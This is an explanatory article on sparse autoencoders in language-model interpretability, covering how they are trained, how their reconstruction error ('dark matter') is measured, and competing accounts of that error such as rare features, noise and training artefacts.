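# What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained in neural networks

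## How a sparse autoencoder describes a model and what it leaves out

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites those numbers as a short sum of directions that a person can try to name, such as one for French text or one for the Golden Gate Bridge. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network gets from its input to its output. The sum never matches the original numbers exactly. Since 2024 researchers have called the difference the "dark matter" of interpretability, and they disagree about what it consists of.

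### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both sublayers add their output to a running sum called the residual stream, so the vector halfway up the model is the sum of what the layers below have contributed. An activation, written $x$, is the vector for one token at one layer. In mid-sized open models such as Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it has a few thousand entries.

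Those entries rarely mean anything one at a time. Most attempts to read them start from the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put in roughly this form:

$$x \approx a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + a_3 w_3 + \dots$$

Each $w_j$ is a fixed direction belonging to one feature, and $a_j$ is the strength of that feature on the current token. The best-known evidence for such directions comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A feature here is a property the network represents, whether or not anyone has found it. Elhage and colleagues had no definition of a feature that fully satisfied them. They treated it as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this was slightly circular.

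Chris Olah, a co-author, later called the 2022 wording confusing. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah separated two claims that it had combined: that every feature is one-dimensional, and that features behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A feature that fills a plane instead of a line can still add and scale. Olah thought most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change, but that the field would have to rethink its basic approach if features were not linear.

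A layer with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. The features then interfere with each other, because an active feature looks like faint activity in every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. There is little interference if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one token.

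Elhage and colleagues observed this in very small networks. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions and varied how often the features were active. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

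Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through an even smaller case, with two features stored in a single number. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off (0), and the network stores only the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. A readout that treats positive $h$ as feature 1 and negative $h$ as feature 2 is wrong only when both features are on and cancel to zero. It recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is 99% at $p = 0.01$. A linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the features are. Reading features out of superposition therefore takes a nonlinear step, such as the one in a sparse autoencoder.

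Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, as experimenters do for a toy network. Superposition is therefore an assumption of the method, and researchers cannot check the method's output against the true features.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activations really are sparse sums of unknown directions, a large enough pile of activations ought to reveal the directions. A sparse autoencoder looks for them with two equations:

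$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

The left-hand equation, the encoder, multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. Each $z_i$ is the strength of one latent, a unit of the autoencoder. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each latent's strength by that latent's direction $d_i$ (an "atom") and adds up the results. The directions together form the dictionary. Its width $m$ is the number of directions, which is much larger than the number of entries in $x$. Many papers call the latents "features". Shi and colleagues avoid this because the method has to establish whether a latent matches a feature of the model. Researchers choose the width, so a dictionary of 30 million latents is not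 evidence that the model has 30 million features.

Training adjusts the matrices, offsets and directions to minimise, on average over many activations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the squared error of the copy. $S$ is a penalty for using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the error. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given training method and width, a sparser description is typically less accurate.

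Early autoencoders for language models used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, for $\sigma$, and the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the strengths, for $S$. This penalty depends on how strong a latent is as well as whether it is active. Suppose a feature has true strength 3 and $\lambda$ is 0.6. The autoencoder's optimal estimate is the $a$ that minimises $(3-a)^2 + 0.6a$, which is 2.7. Researchers call this systematic underestimation "shrinkage".

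ReLU causes a similar problem by another route. The encoder's raw value for a latent is often slightly above zero even when the feature is absent. Say it is 3 when the feature is present and wanders up to 0.3 when it is not. Lowering the offset by 0.3 gets rid of the false alarms, but it also turns every 3 into 2.7. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which has a learned threshold $\theta$ for each latent:

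$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A JumpReLU autoencoder sets a latent to zero if its activation is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A threshold of 0.3, for example, removes weak false activations but leaves an activation of 3 at 3. The training penalty counts the active latents, regardless of how strongly they activate. A tiny change in the threshold usually leaves this count unchanged, so ordinary training gets no useful gradient from it. JumpReLU training instead estimates the gradient of the average loss from activations close to the threshold. Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, uses this design, and many experiments on reconstruction error use Gemma Scope.

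Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied TopK to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. The usual measure of sparsity for any design is L0, the average number of latents active per token. For TopK, L0 is $k$.

The reconstruction error is the vector $x - \hat{x}$. To express its size as one number, researchers compute the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation:

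$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A perfect copy scores 0. An autoencoder that always answered with the average activation would score 1.

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* on three dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Each used fewer than 300 latents on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they did not activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the dictionary was effectively smaller than its width suggests. The team used the L1 penalty and named shrinkage as a significant source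 of harm, separate from whether they had found all the features.

### One activation, three causes of error

Take an activation with only three entries, $x = (3, 1, 0.5)$, and suppose that each axis carries one feature. The dictionary has two atoms, one along the first axis and one along the second. The autoencoder may use one latent per token, and its encoder returns 2.7 where the right answer is 3. The output is then $(2.7, 0, 0)$ and the error is $(0.3, 1, 0.5)$. The squared length of the error is $0.09 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.34$. The squared length of the activation is 10.25, so about 13% is missing. (FVU does the same sum over many activations and measures from their average.)

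The three entries of this error have different causes. For the 0.3, the dictionary has the right direction and the right latent is active, but the encoder sets its activation too low. This accounts for about 7% of the squared error, and a better encoder would remove it without any change to the dictionary. The 1 comes from a feature that is in the dictionary but is excluded by the limit of one active latent. It makes up three quarters of the squared error, and only a looser limit would recover it. The 0.5, a little under a fifth of the total, lies along a direction with no atom. Recovering it requires both a wider dictionary and a looser limit, because if only one latent can be active, the strongest one would still exclude a newly added third atom.

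A dictionary can also reach zero error without separating the features. If one of its atoms points along $(3, 1, 0.5)$, a single latent reproduces the activation perfectly but reveals nothing about the three features inside it. Gao and colleagues note more generally that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent could reproduce every activation exactly and be of no interest. A low FVU is therefore useful only if the latents are also meaningful.

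Researchers can't directly see the feature directions in a real model. They have an error vector with thousands of entries, in which the effects of shrunken strengths, crowded-out latents and missing directions overlap. Some of these causes can be detected. For example, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations they copy, even though JumpReLU was meant to fix shrinkage. A missing direction is harder to diagnose because it could be an undiscovered feature, random variation, or part of a two-dimensional feature that no single atom can cover.

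### Three quantities reported as "unexplained"

FVU measures the error in reconstructing one activation. Explaining a model's behaviour also requires knowing how the latents at one layer produce the latents at the next, which is difficult because the MLP between them responds to any one latent differently depending on the input. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes it as a wide approximation of the MLP sublayer, with a single hidden layer and an L1 penalty to keep it sparse. Shi and colleagues explain that the direct influence of one transcoder latent on a later one then splits into two factors, the strength of the earlier latent on the given input and a number fixed by the weights.

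Researchers can replace the MLPs with transcoders and draw a diagram for a single prompt, with latents as nodes and arrows showing influences from the input tokens through to the predicted word. Because transcoders also make errors, researchers add an unlabelled error node at each layer and token to supply whatever the transcoder got wrong. These nodes guarantee that the diagram matches the model's output on that prompt exactly, so the match is not evidence that the labelled part is adequate.

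This gives three quantities that papers report as the unexplained part. Shi and colleagues list them separately:

- the share of activation variance that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, which is FVU;
- the share of computational paths from input to output, weighted by influence, that pass through at least one error node;
- the share of prompts for which researchers draw the diagram and still come away without a satisfying account.

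Anthropic reports a path figure of 39% for one 18-layer model and a prompt figure of around three quarters for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These figures cannot be converted into each other or into the 35% for Claude 3 Sonnet, so the three do not show a trend.

The small example above shows why the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) doesn't determine how much the error affects the next layer. If that layer reads only the first axis, it receives 2.7 instead of 3 and works almost as before. If it reads only the second axis, it receives 0 instead of 1 and loses all the information it needed. The FVU is 13% in both cases.

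Path scores also depend on path length. If a tenth of the influence arriving at every step comes from error nodes, a path of two steps avoids them 81% of the time and a path of four steps only 66% of the time. The same quality of reconstruction can thus produce quite different path scores in a shallow diagram and a deep one. The prompt figure also depends on human judgement, because a diagram with few error nodes can be too tangled to follow, and one with many can still make the main idea clear. The researchers behind the Haiku figure said it was hard to quantify precisely.

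### Why a high "loss recovered" can mislead

Many papers report a fourth number, which looks more reassuring than any of these. Researchers run the model with the autoencoder's output in place of the real activation and see how much worse its predictions become. The yardstick is cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They then compare the damage with that of an ablation, which here means overwriting the whole activation, usually with zeros:

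$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{autoencoder}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

As *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) sets out, an autoencoder that always outputs zero scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%.

The score's denominator is the increase in loss from zeroing the residual stream, which damages the model so badly that almost anything looks good by comparison. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with zeros is 12.0, and the loss with the autoencoder in place is 2.5. The score is 95%, but the 0.5 increase in loss means the model gives the right token, on a geometric average, only about 61% of the probability it gave before. Lowering a good model's loss by that much takes a lot of training compute, because loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows.

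Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder for GPT-4 with 16 million latents and a loss recovered of 98.2%. When they substituted its output at a single layer, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They proposed this comparison with training compute as a more natural measure than loss recovered, which seems right, but few papers report it, and the conversion requires knowing how the model's loss falls with compute.

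The score also depends on the choice of ablation. Some researchers replace the activation with its average instead of with zeros, which raises the loss less. If that brought the ablated loss in the example down to 7.0, the same autoencoder would score 90%. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the baselines match, and none of these scores can be used to identify which part of the model's behaviour depends on what the autoencoder misses.

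### What "dark matter" refers to

The term "dark matter" first had a narrower meaning than it has now. In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Olah suggested that the vast majority of a network's features might be so rare that no practical dictionary would ever resolve them. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope and the features it had found to the brightest stars. He used "dark matter" in its original astronomical sense, for matter that nobody can observe directly but whose influence can be seen.

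A few months later, Engels and colleagues used the phrase for all of the variance in activations that an autoencoder leaves unexplained, whatever its source. That is the common usage today, though the meaning still varies. *Resurrecting the Salmon* uses their method of analysis but applies the phrase to features that the autoencoder has not learned and that a linear map could pick up.

A network can have a lot of dark matter in one of the two original senses and very little in the other. A feature that is active on one token in ten million adds almost nothing to the average variance, so a network could have many of the hidden features Olah described and still have little unexplained variance. A large FVU could also come from the autoencoder underestimating feature strengths, even if no features are hidden.

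There are four competing views of what a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained. The first is that it consists of ordinary features that a wider or better-trained dictionary would find. The second is that much of it is noise in the activations or error that the autoencoder introduces, with little in it to discover. The third is that it is real structure, such as circles, curves or components spread over many directions at once, that a short sum of separate directions can only approximate. The fourth and most pessimistic is that some of what the network computes has no description a human could follow, whatever tool we use.

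## The view that the error is made of features not yet found

The simplest explanation of the error is that it consists of ordinary features, each with its own direction, that are too rare for dictionaries of the current size to include. If so, the method is sound, and the error should shrink as dictionaries grow.

### Concepts without a latent

Olah argued for this view in Anthropic's July 2024 updates, using San Francisco as an example. An autoencoder that had found 13 million features had latents for some of the city's neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer in the training text. Similarly, Claude could say who Chris Olah was, but the team was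 a long way from finding a "Chris Olah" feature.

Templeton and colleagues had already tested whether their dictionaries contained latents for concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet knew. They gave Sonnet a prompt ending in the name of a concept, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Sonnet write an explanation of each. A human rater then judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the dictionary with 34 million latents.

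They then took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurred in text like the autoencoder's training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, and rare ones did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, that is a little under once in 12 million tokens. By extrapolation, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Rarity seems to matter for images too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an autoencoder for bird photographs that had no latent for purple underparts, because very few birds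 in the data had them.

The coffee-shop argument is weakest in assuming that anything Claude can talk about has its own feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together specify New York City. A coffee shop might likewise be represented by a combination of features for its neighbourhood, trade and name. In that case a dictionary could reconstruct the activation without a latent for the shop, and the missing latent would add nothing to the error. Olah's factor of a hundred is an estimate of the number of concepts, and there could be far fewer features.

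### How much variance rare features can hold

Even if an autoencoder had missed a hundred times as many features as it found, the error would not necessarily be large, because each rare feature adds very little to the average variance. Their total contribution depends on how quickly features get rarer. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) starts from a simple model of this.

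Rank the features from most to least common, and suppose that feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ of tokens. A small $\alpha$ means a heavy tail, in which frequency falls slowly down the ranking. Every feature has strength 1 when present and 0 otherwise, its direction is perpendicular to all the others, and a single latent reproduces it exactly. A feature without a latent then adds 1 to the squared error each time it occurs, which is $p_i$ on average. The best use of $m$ latents is to cover the $m$ most common features, and the remaining error is

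$$\sum_{i>m} p_i \;\propto\; \int_m^\infty i^{-(1+\alpha)}\,di \;=\; \frac{m^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

So the error falls as $m^{-\alpha}$. The sparsity penalty adds a loss for the covered features, but it does not change the exponent. The loss of real dictionaries also falls roughly as a power of their width. This is only weak evidence for the model, because features that each need many latents can produce a power law too.

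Dividing the error by the sum over all features gives the share of variance that lies beyond the first million:

| $\alpha$ | Share of variance beyond the millionth feature |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 24% |
| 0.34 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.08% |

Undiscovered features could explain a large part of the error of a million-latent dictionary if $\alpha$ is 0.1, but almost none of it if $\alpha$ is 0.5, however many remain undiscovered.

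Nobody knows the true value of $\alpha$. Michaud and colleagues tried using the exponents that describe how language models' loss falls as the models get bigger, on the speculative premise that both curves reflect the same distribution of features. Published estimates of that exponent are 0.07 and 0.34, which cover nearly the whole range of the table. They also ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they were active and measured slopes of −0.74 and −0.57. They read these as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, but this looks like a mistake, because the slope in their own formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make both values of $\alpha$ negative. Taken literally, negative values mean that the tail's share approaches 100% as the number of features grows. It would be rash to take them literally, because the slopes come from the hundredth to the ten-thousandth latent,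 far from the tail, and latents can differ from features in how often they are active.

Templeton and colleagues speculated that their frequency threshold is connected to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item is $1/n$ as common as the first. This corresponds to $\alpha = 0$, where the share in the tail depends on how many features exist. If a dictionary contains the 13 million most common features, and there are 1.3 billion in total, as Olah's factor of a hundred would imply, then the missing features account for about 21% of the variance. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% unexplained, so on these assumptions rare features could account for more than half of the error.

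These figures all assume that rare features are as strong as common ones when they are active. Variance grows with the square of strength, so rare features that were twice as strong would contribute four times as much variance. Researchers can't measure the strength of features they haven't found.

### Dictionaries trained on one subject

A more direct test is to train an autoencoder on text where the rare features are common. Medical terms that rarely appear on the web appear often in medical exams, so an autoencoder trained only on medical text can learn latents for them.

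*Resurrecting the Salmon* tried this on Gemma 2, training JumpReLU autoencoders on layer 20 activations from about 195,000 clinical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens) and comparing them with Gemma Scope autoencoders. The medical autoencoders consistently explained about 15–20% more variance. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear, whereas the Gemma Scope latents the paper lists for comparison include ones for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

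The team also fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the activation. When a feature has no atom in the dictionary, its contribution stays in the error, but a linear map can partly recover it because its direction is still present in the activation. The medical dictionaries left a smaller, less linearly predictable error than Gemma Scope, as one would expect if they had picked up features that Gemma Scope missed. But they also left more variance that neither the dictionary nor the linear map could account for. Missing features don't obviously explain this remaining variance.

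An autoencoder usually does better on the kind of text it was trained on, and some of the gain could come from a better-fitted encoder instead of new features. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoided this problem by leaving the original autoencoder unchanged. They trained a second one, with only 1,024 latents, to predict the first one's error on text from one domain, then added the two outputs. For an autoencoder they had trained on Qwen 2.5 7B with English educational web pages, this raised the share of variance explained from 0.571 to 0.716 on chemistry, from 0.693 to 0.774 on United Nations debates, and from 0.455 to 0.725 on Russian. It also improved the model's predictions. When the autoencoder output replaced the activation, the cross-entropy loss on Russian was 4.72 with the first autoencoder alone and 2.06 with both.

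The combined dictionary used about five more latents per token (62 instead of 57 on Russian), and such a small increase seems unlikely to explain the gain. The new latents also don't look like corrections to the strength of old ones, because their directions were less similar to those of the old latents than the directions produced by two other ways of extending the dictionary. A large part of the error, at least on Russian, was therefore made of features with no latent. The gain was smaller, from 0.657 to 0.713, for a public Llama 3.1 dictionary that was already better on Russian.

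It is less clear what this implies for the error on ordinary text. Russian is a major language that was scarce in one dictionary's training data, so it is a poor stand-in for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. On general web text, the Qwen dictionary explained 0.719 of the variance before the additions and between 0.717 and 0.719 after them. This result doesn't settle whether the remaining 28% is spread over thousands of subjects or is something else, because a thousand latents for chemistry should make no visible difference in either case.

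### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used ordinary text to study what a larger dictionary contains that a smaller one lacks. They trained eight autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They then added latents from a larger autoencoder to the sum that a smaller one computes. The mean squared error should fall if an added latent brings new information, and rise if it overlaps with latents already there, because the same information then enters the sum twice.

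The similarity of directions was a good predictor of whether adding a latent would help or hurt reconstruction. Latents whose cosine similarity to every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to help, and those with a closer match tended to hurt. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new by this standard. Adding them all to the 768-latent dictionary cut its mean squared error by almost 10%.

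One of the new latents was for the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The smaller dictionary's error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere, a gap twice as large as the one in the dictionary that had the latent. The other new latents showed a similar pattern on average. This is good evidence that part of a small dictionary's error comes from specific missing features, and it suggests that the error should be largest on inputs where those features are active.

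But going from 768 to 1,536 latents lowers the error from 2.72 to 2.22, or 18%, and the new latents account for only about half of that drop. The rest comes from replacing old latents with their counterparts in the larger dictionary, which are often narrower versions or combinations of the old ones. Leask and colleagues, for example, broke down an "Einstein" latent into parts such as scientists, famous people and Germany. The drop in error therefore doesn't measure how many new features the larger dictionary has found.

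In GPT-2 Small, the first doubling of dictionary width cut the error by 18%, the fourth by 10% and the seventh by 6%, whereas the discrete model predicts the same percentage cut each time. This could mean that the error levels off above zero, although the team trained every dictionary on the same 300 million tokens, which may have been too few for the widest ones.

Leask and colleagues concluded that wider dictionaries are unlikely to converge on one true list of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They prove that if activations are exact sparse sums of fixed directions, and certain regularity conditions hold, a dictionary too small for all the features still recovers the most common ones, and a larger dictionary recovers more. In their account, a wide enough dictionary should no longer contain combined latents like "Einstein".

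They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents reappeared in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Some broad latents, such as one for the prefix "a", got worse as the width increased but recovered at still larger widths. So the common features seem stable, at least in these models, and growing a dictionary does more than reshuffle its contents.

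The theorem is much less useful for the tail. It guarantees recovery only of features whose frequency exceeds some constant times the combined frequency of all the features that do not fit in the dictionary. Under the power law above, with the constant set to 1, it guarantees that a million latents will recover roughly the top 60 features if $\alpha$ is 0.5, and none if $\alpha$ is 0.1. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees. Still, the guarantee is weakest when the tail is heavy, and missing features could make up much of the error only in that case.

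### The cost of reaching the tail

Even if the error does consist of rare features, finding them may take too much compute. The compute needed to train an autoencoder grows with its width multiplied by the number of training steps. If the autoencoder must see each feature some fixed number of times to learn it, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, the training data must also grow in proportion to the width. A hundred times as many latents would then take about ten thousand times the compute. The team expected that getting all the features in all the layers of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training Sonnet itself, and called this untenable.

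Researchers who care about one subject can avoid most of this work. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used 9,200 tokens of physics text to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from a web corpus, then fine-tuned an existing 16,384-latent dictionary for Gemma 2B on the retrieved text. Its latents covered more of the rare words in physics papers than the latents of a copy fine-tuned on the whole corpus. This method works only if researchers already know which subject to look for.

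Olah accepted the objection about computation, and thought that whether the rarest features can ever be resolved depends on finding dictionary learning methods that are orders of magnitude more efficient. Olah suggested studying such features indirectly, through their effects. The difficulty of resolving them also makes the view hard to refute. If a wider dictionary fails to remove the error, defenders of the view can always reply that the missing features are rarer still.

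## The view that the error is noise or a product of the method

A dictionary could contain every feature and still reconstruct activations badly. One possible reason is that part of each activation is noise, with no pattern that recurs across tokens and so no feature to find. Another is that the autoencoder can get the strengths and directions of features wrong even when the features are present in the activations. Under either explanation, the error contains few undiscovered features. Noise would be a reason to stop searching for them, while a faulty method would be a reason to improve the method and to distrust some of the latents it has already produced.

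"Noise" here means variation in the activations that no short list of directions describes, such as by-products of earlier layers' calculations, which later layers may or may not ignore. It is not random fluctuation, because a language model produces the same activations every time it processes the same text.

### An error that levels off

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of many widths and fitted a curve to their errors. The fit was substantially better when they added a constant to the power law:

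$$\text{error}(m) = c\,m^{-\beta} + e$$

Here $m$ is the dictionary's width and $e$ is the error that would remain however large $m$ became. They had expected $e$ to be zero, because an arbitrarily wide autoencoder can reproduce every activation exactly.

Their formula for GPT-4 also depends on $k$, the number of active latents. At $k = 32$, the formula gives a constant of about 20% of the variance. A dictionary with 16 million latents would have another 10% of error that shrinks with width, but halving that 10% would take about 70 times as many latents. By this formula, about two thirds of this dictionary's error would remain however wide it became. Shi and colleagues point out that the constant extrapolates the fitted curve beyond the measured widths and does not prove that any error is irreducible.

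Gao and colleagues suspected that noise contributes to the error. To see how noise would behave, they trained autoencoders on random Gaussian vectors with 768 entries, the same number as in GPT-2 Small's activations. The exponent $\beta$ was 0.04, against about 0.26 for the real activations. At 0.26, doubling the number of latents removes 16% of the error, and halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents. At 0.04, doubling removes less than 3%, and halving the error takes more than 30 million times as many. If activations are part structure and part noise, adding latents will remove the structured error first, and the error will then fall more slowly.

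This shows that noise would bend the curve, but not that it did. Gao and colleagues say they don't fully understand the constant. A heavy tail of rare features could produce much the same curve. With the heaviest tail considered in the previous section ($\alpha = 0.07$), doubling the width removes only 5% of the error, and over the widths that researchers can feasibly train, such a slow decline is hard to distinguish from a constant.

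Error can also fall without the dictionary finding new features. Shi and colleagues review a construction by Makelov and colleagues, who drew points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so that the data had two features and everything else was noise. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two latents, because the extra latents covered the noise.

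### Signals spread over many directions

Noise is difficult for a sparse autoencoder because it has no preferred directions. Suppose a signal is equally strong along 1,000 perpendicular directions. Each direction carries a thousandth of its squared length, so 50 active latents capture 5%. Real noise is uneven on any one token, and an autoencoder can use whichever directions happen to be strongest, but this helps only so much. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, consider Gaussian variation spread evenly over $N$ perpendicular directions, with one atom for each. They prove that a TopK code with $k$ active latents captures, on average, at most this share of it:

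$$\frac{k}{N}\,\big(2\ln(2N) + 2\big)$$

For $N = 768$ and $k = 32$ the bound is 69%, well above the actual average of about 25%. The bound still shows that if $k$ stays fixed while $N$ grows, the captured share goes to zero. To keep capturing a constant share, $k$ has to grow almost in proportion to $N$, and then the code is no longer sparse.

Real dictionaries have many more atoms than dimensions, so they can fit a given noise vector better than the theorem allows. The 0.04 exponent in the Gaussian experiment measures how slowly this advantage grows with width.

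The theorem applies to any evenly spread signal, including a meaningful one, so what a sparse dictionary fails to capture is not necessarily noise. Ma and colleagues consider text in which a model reasons step by step. They suppose that a recurring word like "wait" has one direction, while the many ways of phrasing and ordering the steps are spread over a large number of others. A sparse code would then keep the word and drop most of the rest. In their experiments, inserting a few associated tokens into ordinary text also activated 45% to 90% of the latents that seemed to mark reasoning.

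### Errors that training builds in

Some of the error would be there even in noiseless data. The best understood source is the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. For a feature of true strength $a$, minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives an estimate of $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, every active feature loses 0.2, so a strength of 3 becomes 2.8 and a strength of 0.5 becomes 0.3. A feature weaker than 0.2 disappears. The loss matters most for weak features, since the squared error is 16% of the squared strength when $a = 0.5$ but only 0.4% when $a = 3$.

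In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues removed shrinkage by splitting the encoder into two parts. One part determines which latents are active, the other sets their strengths, and the penalty applies only to the first. Reconstructions from standard autoencoders were systematically too short, increasingly so at higher $\lambda$, while those from gated autoencoders were about the right length. Gated autoencoders also needed half as many active latents for comparable accuracy. Scaling the strengths back up in a standard autoencoder is not always enough, because the penalty can also push the encoder and decoder directions away from their best values.

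Gao and colleagues checked for shrinkage by keeping the directions and the set of active latents fixed and searching for strengths that reduced the error. The strengths rose on average in ReLU autoencoders but not in TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty, although the error still fell noticeably there. Shrinkage cannot explain the constant in the scaling fit, because that constant also comes from TopK autoencoders.

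Dead latents, which have stopped activating, are a more mundane problem. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without countermeasures. If the remaining latents perform like a dictionary of their own size, a 90% loss multiplies the part of GPT-2 Small's error that shrinks with dictionary size by about 1.8. The team largely solved the problem by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a training term that makes dead latents predict the current error. Only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent dictionary were dead.

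*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different fault, which affects narrow dictionaries. If a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, and the features are correlated, merging features into one latent lowers the reconstruction loss. Suppose there are two perpendicular features of strength 1, and feature B appears in half the cases where feature A does, and never without it. The dictionary has one latent, which activates at a fixed strength whenever A is present. If its atom points along A alone, the squared error is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so it averages 0.5. If the atom is A plus half of B, the squared error is always 0.25. The merged atom halves the error, but it adds some of B to the output even when B is absent. Chanin and colleagues think both conditions, too few latents and correlated features, almost certainly hold for language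 models.

However, Shi and colleagues note that a model can itself merge correlated features, in which case a merged latent in the dictionary describes the model correctly.

The number of active latents, or L0, also matters. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model in which 11 features were active on average, and trained autoencoders with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the autoencoder learned the true features exactly. At 18, it learned some meaningless mixtures but still got many latents right. At 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, because the autoencoder mixed features that tend to occur together. In a smaller model with a true L0 of 2, lowering the autoencoder's L0 to 1.8 was enough to cause mixing. Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that many commonly used dictionaries have too low an L0. Researchers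 who lower L0 to make a description easier to read may therefore make the whole dictionary less accurate.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much error such faults can cause together. The researchers generated 100-dimensional vectors, each the sum of about 20 features from a known set of 3,200, with no noise added. Some features were far more common than others. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and the correct L0, yet all four designs left about 29% of the variance unexplained. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

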